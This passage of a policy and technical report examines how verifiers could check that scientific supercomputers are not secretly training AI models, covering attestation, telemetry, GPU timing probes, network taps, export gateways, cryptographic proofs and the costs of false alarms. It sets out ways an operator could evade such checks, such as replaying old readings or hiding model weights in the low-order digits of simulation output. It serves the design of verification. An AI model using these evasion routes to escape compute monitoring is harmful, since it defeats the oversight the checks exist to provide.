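Confidential computing can also interfere with some of the other checks. It is designed to protect customers from whoever runs the machine, so a customer could use it to hide a job's memory from the computing centre's staff. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the full confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. A verifier might therefore lose the readings that show whether a declared 64-bit simulation is using the chip's 16-bit matrix units. For an ordinary research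 allocation, a centre would probably learn more by keeping its access to users' files and the performance counters.

### From an approved program to no training

Suppose a verifier receives a valid report that names an approved build of a simulation program. To conclude that the chips did no training, the verifier also has to assume that:

- the chip's key is still secret
- the approved file contains only the source code that the verifier examined
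- the program cannot train a model, whatever its users tell it to do
- the same program kept running after the report
- no other work ran on these chips at another time, or on other chips

Whether the key stays secret depends on who the evader is. A tenant has no physical access to the machine, but an operator can open it and attach equipment. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't address sophisticated physical attacks. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related security hardware from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, but others are permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestation from inside a hostile state's data centre is unlikely to be enough on its own.

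A valid report also goes out of date. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, whereas a climate simulation may run for weeks. Baker and colleagues suggest requesting new reports at random times, or building in a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. These measures can confirm that the firmware is still in place, but the simulation program could load new code without changing the firmware.

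Even continuous attestation covers only the sessions the operator reveals. An operator could run an approved simulation during the day, restart the machines at night for training, and hand over only the daytime reports. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip securely count the signed records it produces, so that a missing record leaves a gap in the count. The verifier could also use compute accounting to look for chip-hours that no record covers.

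### What LAMMPS can do besides simulate

The assumption that an approved program cannot train a model is weakest for scientific codes. For example, every run of LAMMPS, the molecular dynamics program in the earlier metal example, follows an input script in the program's own command language, which has variables, loops and conditions. Depending on how a centre builds the program, a script can also run Python code and load plug-ins, which are separately compiled files that add new functions.

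Some of the code that reaches the GPU doesn't exist yet when the processor measures the program. When LAMMPS uses OpenCL, a system for programming chips from different manufacturers, it compiles its GPU routines while it runs, so a measurement of the program file doesn't include the compiled routines.

LAMMPS can also load machine-learning software for legitimate reasons. Some extensions that let it use a trained potential rely on PyTorch, which can calculate gradients for a model's weights as well as forces on atoms. A verifier who banned every program containing PyTorch would therefore exclude honest chemists, but allowing it would mean approving software that can train models.

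Attesting a full-featured LAMMPS build, like attesting a Python installation, confirms which tool the user had but not what they did with it. A simulation of metal being stretched could have the same fingerprint as a job whose plug-in did something unrelated.

### Narrowing what the program can do

A verifier could respond in three ways, each of which supports a different part of the inference.

| Response | What it adds | What remains uncertain |
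|---|---|---|
| Attesting the inputs too | Identifies the script, data files and plug-ins | What those files do, and what the program reads later |
| Restricting the build | Removes Python, plug-ins and training software | Whether users can still find a way to train |
| Making the build reproducible | Links the approved file to source code that anyone can compile | What the source code allows users to do |

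Attesting the inputs works well when they are short and readable. The metal simulation might need a script of a few dozen lines, a file of starting positions and a table of forces, and an inspector could read the script in minutes. A trained potential is harder to check because it consists of millions of numbers with no obvious meaning. For AI training data, Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator show where a sample came from, for instance by pointing to its position in a public dataset. A verifier could similarly compare a potential's hash with that of the published file, though this wouldn't help with a potential the group trained itself.

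Restricting the build is practical for LAMMPS because many of its features are optional packages. A centre could leave out Python, plug-ins and machine learning, and remove compilers from the virtual machine LAMMPS runs in. The script language would remain, but it processes commands one at a time on the main processor and would be far too slow to train a large model. Groups that need a trained potential could use a build that calculates forces but has no routine for updating or saving weights. A separate red team would have to try to train a model with such a build to show how much protection this gives.

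With a reproducible build, two people who compile the same source code with the same tools get identical files. The verifier can then compile the public LAMMPS code and compare the resulting file's hash with the attested one, without trusting the operator's copy. This is harder in practice because centres adjust programs to their own machines, compilers may insert dates or folder names, and some GPU libraries are available only in compiled form. A group that has modified LAMMPS would also have to show the verifier its changes.

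The three responses work best together, but nobody appears to have tried combining them on a production simulation code. The combination would suit a weather centre that runs one program every day much better than a university machine where hundreds of users compile their own software.

Baker and colleagues describe another option, in which trusted system software examines a program while it runs. Because the software would inspect the actual code and data movements, it could catch training started by a script or plug-in. For example, it might detect that the same block of memory is repeatedly included in sums across the whole cluster, as weights are in training. But the operator could disguise the weights, and Baker and colleagues consider identifying disguised weights an open research problem.

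### Protecting telemetry from the operator

A verifier who cannot rule out training by inspecting the code may turn to the chip's telemetry. But an operator can use software to forge these readings, and a better classifier would not solve that problem.

Rahman and Tajdari therefore require three safeguards:

1. The monitor must read the counters through a path that the operator cannot alter, for example inside firmware that the chip checks when it starts. This prevents the operator from changing the values at their source.
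2. The chip must sign the readings with a hardware key before sending them, and include a nonce from the verifier. This prevents the operator from substituting another job's readings or replaying old ones.
3. The hardware must attest the monitoring program, including the classifier. Otherwise the operator could install a version that labels every job as permitted.

Replaying old readings could be especially convincing at a scientific centre, because a simulation that repeats the same loop for weeks produces very similar readings each day. Signing the readings without a nonce would not prevent this, since the old readings would also have valid signatures.

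Rahman and Tajdari present these safeguards as requirements but did not build them. The detection rates they report apply to a dishonest operator only if all three safeguards work. The safeguards matter less against a dishonest tenant, because the centre can collect the readings itself.

### Probes that don't rely on trusted counters

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tried to measure a GPU's activity without trusting the chip or the computer that controls it. In their method, a verifier sends the GPU a task and times the answer. If other work is using the same parts of the chip, the answer arrives late. They tested four kinds of task:

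- A search puzzle asks for a number x whose hash H(x) falls below a target. If each guess succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p guesses on average, and many parts of the chip can guess at once.
- A delay puzzle consists of calculations that the chip has to do one after another, so its timing is more predictable.
- A matrix puzzle keeps the matrix units busy, which are also the units that do most of the work in AI training.
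- A memory test fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and later asks for a hash that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room, fetching it takes longer.

For the memory test, the expected delay is roughly

extra time ≈ amount of data moved ÷ speed of the connection to the GPU

On an H100 GPU with a 60-gigabyte block of random data, moving the block to the computer's main memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. The test also detected a language model with 72 billion weights, because the model was large enough to push part of the block out of the GPU's memory. The other three tasks took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

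Running the three puzzles continuously used extra power and memory and slowed the language models. The memory test ran at random moments within a two-minute range and hardly affected power or speed, but it occupied a large share of the card's memory.

These experiments show that a verifier can detect other work on a GPU, but not that it can identify the work as training. The competing programs were all language models running inference, and none did training or simulation. Monfared and colleagues also did not set a threshold for raising an alarm, so the study gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

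The memory test might work better with simulations than with language models, because many simulations leave most of the memory free. The metal simulation needs less than 1 gigabyte per card. On a 40-gigabyte card, the verifier could fill most of the rest with random data, leaving no room for the 7 gigabytes per card that training a model with 7 billion weights would add. The test could also work for most of the VASP jobs on Perlmutter, which left most of the card's memory free.

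An operator might still keep the random data on a spare GPU and use that GPU to answer the verifier. Monfared and colleagues propose a numerical test for identifying a GPU's model, but it cannot distinguish two GPUs of the same model. A verifier would therefore need to know how many GPUs the site has and test them all at the same time. The matrix puzzle could be a second check, because hidden training would compete with it for the matrix units that LAMMPS leaves idle.

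### Recording traffic between the chips

Baker and colleagues consider it very hard to put network taps on the links between individual chips, which carry around a terabyte a second and use proprietary technology. Links between servers are easier to access and carry around 100 gigabytes a second. At that rate, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the verifier would have to record random samples or analyse the data immediately.

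The metal simulation and ordinary training should produce clearly different traffic. If each card exchanges data about a layer three atoms deep at the edges of its region, it sends about 3 megabytes per step, 250 times a second, mostly to its neighbours. Training a model with 7 billion weights would instead require the cards to average about 14 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients at each update. A verifier might be able to tell the two apart by the size and destination of the messages, without reading their contents.

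Some real cases would be less clear, because seismic inversion also sums gradients across the whole machine, and training that synchronises less often sends far less data. In these cases, the verifier would need the contents of the messages to work out which program produced them. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem even for AI workloads.

Encryption creates a conflict between taps and attestation. Blackwell systems in confidential mode encrypt even the links between GPUs in one server, so a tap on those links cannot read the data. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the keys only to chips that the operator supervises, or using confidential computing only for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware.

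### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose a simpler place for the taps in their April 2026 paper from Oxford, at the boundary between the data centre and the outside world. Their gateway works as follows:

1. It overwrites the spare fields in each packet of data, where an operator could hide a message. The operator and verifier generate the replacement values together, so neither can choose them.
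2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only those to the verifier.
4. The operator stores the contents themselves.
5. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility that checks whether the declared work would have produced it.

Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment without interfering with it, so they don't need a processor that both trust. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving a language model, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of stored contents would take at most about 1,260 petabytes. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

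At a scientific centre, these hashes would establish which input files arrived, which results left, and when, so an operator could not invent a simulation's published output months later and claim that it had left in March. The records could also expose a large transfer with no scientific explanation. A model with 190 billion weights, about the size a large award on Frontier could train, would occupy 380 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, compared with 19 gigabytes for the metal simulation's snapshots. A climate project might legitimately export many terabytes, so the verifier would have to examine the contents as well as the volume.

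The scheme's greatest weakness is that data can be hidden inside legitimate output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could hide about 40 megabits of data a second in the text a language model generates, because a rerun doesn't reproduce that text perfectly. At that rate, the cluster could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Simulation output could have the same problem, since the last digits of each number often differ between an honest run and its rerun. Suppose the metal group exports its full saved states, which total 77 gigabytes, and the verifier can reproduce only seven of every eight bits. The remaining bits could hold almost 10 gigabytes of other data, enough for a model with nearly 5 billion weights. The verifier could eliminate most of this space by having the gateway remove the digits a rerun cannot confirm, or by requiring code that reproduces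 its results exactly.

Cankaya and colleagues say that the gateway prevents the export of hidden results but not the hidden work itself, so it does nothing about a model that stays inside the data centre. It also doesn't limit secret communication into the data centre. Their design assumes that guards and physical barriers block every other route, including radio signals and, presumably, disks carried by hand. They expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months, but so far they have only a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second. They designed the system for language-model traffic, so its use on scientific data is untested.

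### Cryptographic proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier confirm that a program produced a given result without rerunning it. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the secret inputs, which would appeal to a site that wants to show it ran a declared simulation without revealing its data.

The main obstacle is how long the proof takes to create. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, creating a proof has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than AI inference, but the gap has narrowed in the past two years. Proofs that keep pace with the largest models may become practical in the coming years.

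Faster methods exist, but they give weaker guarantees. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports a method about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof for one forward pass of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, 2026) describes a method that records a program's intermediate results and checks a random sample of them. This cuts the time to create a proof from minutes to milliseconds.

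These methods were developed for neural networks, and none of the three publications reports a test on a simulation code. The metal simulation would be a much larger task than a forward pass. It updates 8 million atoms 20 million times, which comes to about 1.6 × 10^17 operations if each update takes 1,000. Llama-2-7B needs about 1.4 × 10^10 operations to process one word or part of a word, roughly a ten-millionth as many. Most proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the 64-bit floating-point arithmetic in scientific codes would require additional computation.

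Proving a few randomly chosen segments would be more realistic. But if the verifier may see the data, it can rerun those segments on trusted hardware instead. Proofs would be most useful where the operator refuses to reveal the inputs, as a weapons laboratory probably would. Even then, a valid proof would not rule out that the same chips also trained a model.

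## What the checks cost honest scientists

Most of the people a verifier checks will not be hiding AI training, but the checks still burden them through slower computing, staff time, delay, disclosure of confidential work, and the harm of false accusations. Researchers have measured the slowdown directly. Nobody has yet checked scientific jobs for hidden training on a large scale, so estimates of staff time and delay have to be based on related rules and the ordinary running of computing centres.

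### From slower jobs to false accusations

How much a check slows a job depends mainly on the measuring tool. Rahman and Tajdari found that reading basic telemetry once a second had no measurable effect on the monitored program. They contrast this with a method that relies on Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool for debugging individual GPU routines, which adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time. A one-hour simulation would then take 13 to 54 hours, so a centre could use this method only on short samples.

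More frequent readings can also use little computing power. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) describes monitoring 319 GPUs on a Princeton University research cluster ten times a second for several months. The monitoring program used about 0.9% of one processor core in each machine, which had at least 48 cores, and its effect on the GPUs was negligible. The system described in *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (Darzi, Pareja and Bharadwaj, 2025) took 100 readings a second and added 1.21% to the load on the main processor.

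Reruns cost much more. The timing test of the ocean simulation described earlier would use 72,000 chip-hours, or $144,000 at the $2 per H100-hour that Baker and colleagues assume. If that time came out of the project's own award, an honest group would lose about 3% of its computing time.

One guide to the staff time involved is a US proposal published in the Federal Register (2024) under the since-rescinded executive order. It would have required quarterly reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and on very large clusters. The Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to qualify and estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if all 15 qualified. Universities and research centres could count as companies, but the cluster threshold was about seven times Frontier's peak speed, so few scientific machines would have met it.

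Rules that reach every research group cost more. COGR's *Research Security and the Cost of Compliance* (2022) surveyed 26 American institutions about a requirement for researchers to disclose their outside funding and affiliations. The 22 larger institutions expected it to cost them an average of $444,008 in the first year, and the four smaller ones expected an average of $100,202. These figures are rough because COGR represents research institutions and surveyed volunteers. They include one-time costs, but COGR expects much of the spending to recur. Staff are also scarce. Northeastern University has one and a half full-time employees for research-security compliance, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025).

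A short check can cause a long delay if it sends a job back to the queue. On the Princeton cluster, the median wait was nearly two hours for a job on one GPU and two days for a job on several, and a two-day delay would make a weather forecast useless. A centre could avoid most of this harm by letting a flagged job continue while staff ask about it. If the centre did pause a project, it should also suspend any deadline for using the award.

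The hardest harm to estimate is that of a false accusation. Some institutions told the National Academies that their main concerns about research-security rules included "chilling effects" on international collaboration and on recruiting scholars. Scientists who repeatedly had to explain an unusual program might similarly avoid using it. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025) that hardware monitoring could also enable unreasonable surveillance of people with legitimate uses for their chips.

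### Most alarms will be false

If a centre ran 10,000 honest jobs and ten hidden training runs, the honest jobs would cause 306 false alarms at Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Their classifier detected 98.9% of training, so it would probably catch all ten hidden runs. Only ten of the 316 alarms, or about 3%, would then be correct. The job numbers are illustrative, but most alarms would be false wherever hidden training is rare.

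share of alarms that are true = h × d ÷ (h × d + n × f)

Here h is the number of hidden runs, d the detection rate, n the number of honest jobs and f the false-alarm rate.

A centre could run a second check on the 316 flagged jobs. If this check has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the classifier's, it would wrongly flag only about three of the 306 honest jobs. If it also catches nine of the ten hidden runs, about three-quarters of the jobs still flagged would be hidden runs. The gain is much smaller if both checks tend to make mistakes on the same jobs.

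| Checks used | False alarms | Hidden runs caught | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 306 | 10 | 3% |
| Both, with independent errors | 3 | 9 | 75% |
| Both, if the second wrongly flags 10% of the honest jobs the classifier flagged | 31 | 9 | 23% |
| Both, with the greatest possible overlap | 100 | 9 | 8% |

In the last row, the second check still flags only 1% of all honest jobs, but those are all jobs the classifier has already flagged. Something close to this could happen at a forecasting centre that runs 4D-Var. If the program's backward passes caused a false flag from a classifier based on telemetry, they might also cause one from a power meter. A rerun would be a better second check because its errors come mostly from rounding and software changes, which have little to do with whether a program resembles training.

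The Princeton cluster received 7,399 jobs in ten days, so it would receive 10,000 in about two weeks. If each false alarm took two hours to resolve, 306 of them would occupy nearly eight full-time staff for those two weeks, while three would take six hours in total. The figure of 306 assumes that the 3.06% rate applies to whole jobs, but Rahman and Tajdari scored their classifier on 30-second windows. A job that runs for days contains thousands of windows, so a centre that acted on every flagged window would have far more alarms.

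False alarms would also fall unevenly across users. The Princeton jobs came from 150 users, so if all the work were honest simulation, a 3.06% rate would mean an average of one and a half false alarms per user in ten days, but most users might have none while a few groups with unusual codes had dozens. The centre could reduce the burden by recording why it cleared a program and not asking again until the program changed. It would still have to check that the same program was running, because an evader might disguise training as a cleared program.

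### Who pays under each design

A verifier can check every job, only jobs large enough to matter, a random sample, or only jobs whose measurements contradict their declarations. The choice determines who bears the cost. Consider three examples:

- A student runs a simulation on one A100 for eight hours. Even if the card trained a model the whole time, it would perform only about 3.6 × 10^18 operations at 40% utilisation. It would need about two and a half years to reach the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22.
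- A national centre runs a climate model on 1,000 chips for 100 days. The same chip-hours could provide about 3.5 × 10^24 training operations, which is more than three times the level at which the treaty's ban starts.
- A weapons laboratory runs a classified simulation of the same size as the climate run.

| Jobs checked | Student's job | Climate run | Classified simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every job | Almost no cost unless there is a false alarm | Small cost compared with the size of the project | Continuous exposure of when and how the machine runs |
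| Large jobs | Exempt | Always checked, but the group has staff to respond | Always checked, with secrecy as the main cost |
| Random sample | Rarely checked if sampling is by chip-hour | Parts of the run checked almost every time | Demands for secret data at unpredictable times |
| Contradictions | Often flagged because of poor estimates | Rarely flagged if reference recordings are good | Hard to check without secret details |

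Checking every job places most of the burden on the centre's staff and on users who have no one to help them respond. Its main advantage is that users cannot avoid the check by splitting a run into small jobs. A centre can keep this advantage with little burden by collecting telemetry from everyone but investigating only when a project's total computing use becomes large.

A size limit would spare most users. At Princeton, users requested a single GPU for 95% of jobs. Exempting those jobs would reduce the 306 false alarms to about 15, if the false-alarm rate were the same for larger jobs. The right limit depends on the rule being enforced. If all 319 of Princeton's GPUs trained models continuously for a year at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. A verifier enforcing the European threshold of 10^25 could probably exempt the whole cluster, but one enforcing the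 draft treaty could not. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities.

Random checks spread the burden more widely, but sampling by job would waste most of the effort. If a centre checked 1% of jobs at random, it would have about a 10% chance of picking any of the ten hidden runs. Sampling by chip-hour directs the checks towards large projects, so a climate group should expect a check every year.

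Checking only jobs that contradict their declarations seems fairest, since users can avoid a check by declaring their work accurately, but honest users often get the details wrong. Sheinberg and colleagues found that only about 20% of requested run times were within a factor of two of the actual time. Flagging every larger mismatch would have meant flagging about 5,900 of the 7,399 jobs. Readings can also be misleading. On an A100, the standard utilisation reading can show 100% when a program is using only one of the chip's 108 processing units. Contradictions in the declared code or numerical precision would be more informative, because honest users have little reason to get these wrong. But a careful evader would make the declaration match the readings, so this design also needs some random checks.

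The classified simulation is a problem under all four designs. Exempting it would give a state an obvious place to train. The parties could instead limit the size of an exempt machine by assuming that it spends every hour on training. To stay below 10^24 operations a year, the machine could have only about 79 chips, if each peaks at 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation. A weapons laboratory that needs a supercomputer would be unlikely to accept that limit, so the parties would have to find a way to check the machine without exposing its work.

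### What each check reveals

Basic telemetry contains no code, inputs or results, so Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving. The readings can still reveal something about the work. Copos and Peisert recognised a plasma code from the current drawn by a rack of machines, and Rahman and Tajdari cite research in which magnetic readings from a GPU's power cable revealed a neural network's structure. At a weapons laboratory, even the times when a particular code runs could show how a project is progressing. Running the classifier at the site and releasing only its output would keep the readings private.

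A useful declaration names the code, the size of the problem and perhaps the inputs. Climate scientists may plan to publish all of this, but only after they finish the research. A company testing a possible drug may need to keep the molecule secret for years. The government would have treated submissions as confidential under the proposed rule in the Federal Register. Commercial clouds may also face a legal obstacle. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, argued that a related proposal conflicted with the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts providers from disclosing customer records without lawful process. The same objection may not apply to a university's computing centre.

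A user can often declare a hash of an input file instead of the file itself, and reveal the file only if the verifier selects the job. If the file contains only a few settings, the verifier could discover them by hashing the likely combinations and looking for a match. The user can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it.

Reruns reveal the most, because they need the code, the inputs and the saved states. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning work in a data centre that both sides trust and that reports only whether the declaration is correct, but they consider even secure access to the code a major drawback. Limiting the output reduces what can leak. If the verifier checks 59 segments and receives only a pass or fail for each, the answers contain at most 59 bits, about as much as seven letters of text. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes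 of output could leak algorithms or small amounts of data.

Keeping data for a possible rerun is also a risk, especially if a simulation uses medical records. Baker and colleagues propose several ways to reduce this risk for AI workloads, and these could also work for science. The owners could store the data themselves, encrypt it in their own country, or delete it after a few days if no discrepancy appears. Verifiers could also exempt people with small amounts of data, after checking a sample of them to confirm that they are small users.

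A complete traffic log could expose unpublished results, messages and the names of collaborators. Even with the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, a secure facility would still need access to whatever data the verifier selected. Taps inside the cluster would reveal how a program divides up its problem, even without the contents of the messages, and a weapons laboratory might also object to that.

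A trusted intermediary could limit all these disclosures. Heim and colleagues want computing providers to act as intermediaries between their customers and the regulator, much as banks keep records and check identities under anti-money-laundering rules. Staff at a scientific computing centre could likewise examine a tenant's files under the centre's existing rules and tell the regulator only whether the job was training and how much computing it used. This protects the tenant's secrets, but it works only if the centre is honest.

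If the operator is the suspect, the verifier could rerun the work at the site on a trusted computer that both sides had inspected beforehand. The verdict would be the only information to leave the site. At a weapons laboratory, the computer would probably have to stay too, because its memory might hold secrets. Baker and colleagues describe a similar practice under nuclear safeguards, where inspectors read the logs of monitoring devices at the site while the owner supervises. The owner could also examine a random sample of the devices to check that they do nothing unauthorised.

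### Sensitivity against interruption

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that each job is training, and its user can choose how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to choose a low threshold, to miss as little as possible. A computing provider would choose a higher one to avoid disturbing legitimate customers.

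Both choices can be reasonable. If a missed training run does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, investigating a job is worthwhile when

probability of training > F ÷ (F + M)

A regulator and a centre director could agree about the evidence and still disagree about which jobs to investigate. A regulator who considers a missed training run 99 times as harmful as a false alarm should investigate any job with more than a 1% chance of being training, while a director who considers the two equally harmful should wait until the chance exceeds 50%.

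They also have to interpret the classifier's score correctly. Rahman and Tajdari weighted their examples so that training and other work counted equally, but in the illustration above only about one job in 1,000 is hidden training. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a job is training if the two are equally common. When honest jobs are 1,000 times as common, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 1,000, or a chance of about 0.9%. Even the cautious regulator would need slightly stronger evidence.

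Research computing bodies have commented on related rules, but not on checks for disguised training. CASC, which represents 108 American universities and computing centres, asked in its *Response to OSTP RFI on Strengthening the U.S. Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2025) for security requirements that reflect different levels of risk, consistent rules across agencies, and federal investment in shared secure facilities. A size limit would fit the first request well.

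Computing providers and businesses have objected too. i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, asked the US government to reconsider its proposed identity checks on cloud customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted companies to report AI training and large clusters yearly instead of quarterly. Both groups represent organisations that would bear the costs, so they have a reason to emphasise them. Yearly reports look much too slow for a verifier, since the cluster of 10,000 chips considered earlier could reach 10^25 operations in 29 days.

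Response deadlines might be easier to agree on. In *Comments regarding FAR Case 2017-016* (2025), five higher-education associations (ACE, AAU, APLU, COGR, and EDUCAUSE) opposed an eight-hour deadline for reporting problems with sensitive government information. They expected over-reporting, because staff would still be finding out what had happened, and pointed out that many institutions have no round-the-clock security team. They asked for 72 hours instead.

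A 72-hour deadline for explaining a suspicious job would delay a verifier fairly little, since three days is only about a tenth of the time that cluster needs to reach the European threshold. The greater danger is that an evader would use those days to delete evidence, so a centre could preserve the job's files and readings as soon as an alarm occurred and let the job continue. The same associations thought that a requirement to keep copies of affected systems for 90 days struck a fair balance. If the explanation left doubts, Baker and colleagues would begin any more intrusive checks with people at the site who already have access to the work. They would shut the machine down temporarily only in extreme cases, because of the high economic cost.
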